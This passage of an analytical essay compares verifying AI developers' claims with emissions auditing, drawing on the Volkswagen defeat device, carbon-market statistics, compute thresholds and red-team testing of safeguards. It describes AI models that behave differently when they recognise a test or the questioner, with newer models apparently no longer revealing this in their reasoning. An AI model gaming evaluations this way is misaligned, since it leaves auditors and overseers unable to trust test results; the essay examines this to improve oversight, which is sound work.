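Volkswagen's diesel cars are the obvious comparison from emissions control. In 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that recognised an official test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned on the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers acted deliberately, like the officials in Xi'an who interfered with air monitors, and the engine and its software did only what the engineers had designed them to do.

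An AI model can learn during training to behave differently in tests than in use, without any employee having planned it, and the developer may be as surprised as the auditor. Most safeguards in emissions trading work on people. Prison sentences deter engineers, rotation weakens friendships between verifiers and managers, and investigators can search emails for a plan. These safeguards don't expose a deception that no person planned, although heavy penalties would give the developer a reason to look for one.

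The way researchers exposed Volkswagen is more useful. A team at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors should similarly sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research organisation Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not help auditors anticipate new problems. His objection matters most for rare, catastrophic misuse, which auditors need to prevent before it appears in any sample.

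Auditors can also run the same task under different conditions. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who it said was asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised who was asking. This is no longer visible in newer models, and Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. Such a comparison also works only if the auditor correctly guesses which detail affects the model's behaviour.

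### Errors that do not average out

A carbon market depends on total emissions, so errors at individual plants partly cancel. Suppose 8,700 plants each emit 100,000 tonnes, and each report has an independent random error of typically 5%, or 5,000 tonnes. Random errors grow with the square root of the number of plants, so the total of 870 million tonnes would typically be wrong by about 466,000 tonnes, or 0.05%. (If every operator leans in its own favour, the errors add up instead, which is why verifiers look for bias.)

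The risk from a dangerous capability depends much more on the worst model than on the average one. If tests of ten models each have an independent 5% chance of missing a serious danger, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If somebody uses the misjudged model to make a biological weapon, correct results for the other nine do not offset the harm. A dangerous model can also be copied and spread to many users, whereas a plant's unreported emissions do not multiply after release.

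This contrast is weaker for some AI risks. The harms from bad medical advice and ordinary fraud add up across millions of users, and a regulator could reasonably track their average rate. A missed capability also causes a disaster only if someone finds it, wants to misuse it and gets past the remaining safeguards. If the chance of all three is 1%, the 40% above falls to about 0.5%. Whether 0.5% is tolerable depends on the size of the disaster, and no verification standard can settle that question. For the gravest risks, the certification of aircraft or nuclear plants is a closer precedent than emissions trading, because one failure can kill many people.

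### Frequent new models, few developers and secret evidence

The EU's yearly timetable suits a plant whose boiler changes little from year to year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The last scored well above the company's best public model. Employees can use a model long before the public does, but an auditor who examined Anthropic's models in July and returned a year later would have missed all three while they were new.

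Regulators could deal with this by tying checks to events instead of dates. An EU operator needs new approval before it adds a fuel, and an AI developer could need a new check before it first uses a clearly more capable model internally. The harder problem is that a careful audit might take longer than the interval between models.

Some statistical tools that work on emissions data would not work on five or six AI companies with different products. Calel and colleagues could test thousands of EU reports against Benford's law, and other researchers could look for suspicious gaps in data from more than a hundred Chinese cities. With so few developers, however, a regulator can examine each one closely, which no emissions authority could do with 8,700 plants. Chiodo argues that auditors cannot check a part of development unless their team includes someone with the matching expertise, so the regulator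 would need a broad team.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A steel plant can publish its annual emissions without revealing much about how it makes steel, but evidence about AI capabilities may itself help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers advance faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but cannot judge it for themselves.

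This is more than many emissions verifiers disclose, since EU rules do not require them to publish their working files. But an emissions authority can read such a file and redo the calculations. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have reached a different conclusion. The obvious remedy is to let a regulator with suitable security see everything, even if the public cannot.

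### Which AI claims resemble metered fuel

Verification worked fairly well for the fuel a plant had burned but badly for the baselines of offset projects. AI developers make some claims comparable to each of these, and others that resemble neither.

| Developer's claim | What an auditor can check | Closest equivalent in carbon markets |
|---|---|---|
| "We used this much computing power" | Chip records, electricity bills, training logs | Metered fuel |
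| "The model scored 80% on this test" | A repeat of the test on the same model | A laboratory analysis of a coal sample |
| "The model lacks this dangerous ability" | How hard the testers tried, and whether others can do better | None; later evidence can refute it but not confirm it |
| "Our safeguards are adequate" | Performance against known attacks | An offset baseline |

An auditor can calculate computing power much as an operator calculates emissions from fuel. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run for 90 days at 40% of full speed, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers issue invoices and, like coal merchants, have no interest in understating the quantity. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check how it divides its computing power between uses, according to its *Measurements for understanding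 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Computing power is a less reliable measure of a model's danger than fuel is of emissions. A tonne of a given type of coal always contains about the same amount of carbon, but a given amount of computing power produces better models as training methods improve. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the scale of the first training stage would fit less well as companies turned to other ways of improving models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has since said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Illinois audit bill uses that figure as its threshold. One larger model is enough to bring a company under the bill, but a developer could build very capable models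 without crossing the threshold.

A second team can check a benchmark score by running the same test on an exact copy of the model, and should get a similar result. But a correct score can still mislead, just as a correct analysis of coal can if the operator picked an unrepresentative sample. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the questions may have little to do with the danger being assessed. An auditor can certify the score with confidence, but should state separately what it is evidence of.

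The claim that a model lacks a capability is easier to test than an offset baseline, because it concerns an existing model that anyone with access can examine. One successful demonstration disproves it. The claim partly resembles a baseline when it concerns how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. Researchers can observe the group without the model, whereas an offset auditor can't observe what would have happened to a protected forest without protection.

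Small trials, however, give imprecise estimates. If 8 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it, the model appears to add 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +22 points, so the result is compatible with the model giving no help or a great deal of help. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 8 points.

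**The adequacy of a safeguard.** An auditor can verify that a filter blocked 990 of 1,000 known attacks. Whether that is adequate depends on how many people will try, what new methods they will invent and how much harm the remaining attacks could do. The developer has to forecast all of this and, as with the expected income from a dam, the company making the forecast benefits from an optimistic one. Auditors can hire skilled attackers to test the safeguard, which makes the developer's claim easier to challenge than an emissions baseline. If the filter withstands a month of such attacks, that is some evidence that it works against those attackers and methods. An auditor whom the developer chose and paid should not also judge whether the filter is good enough for the model to be released.
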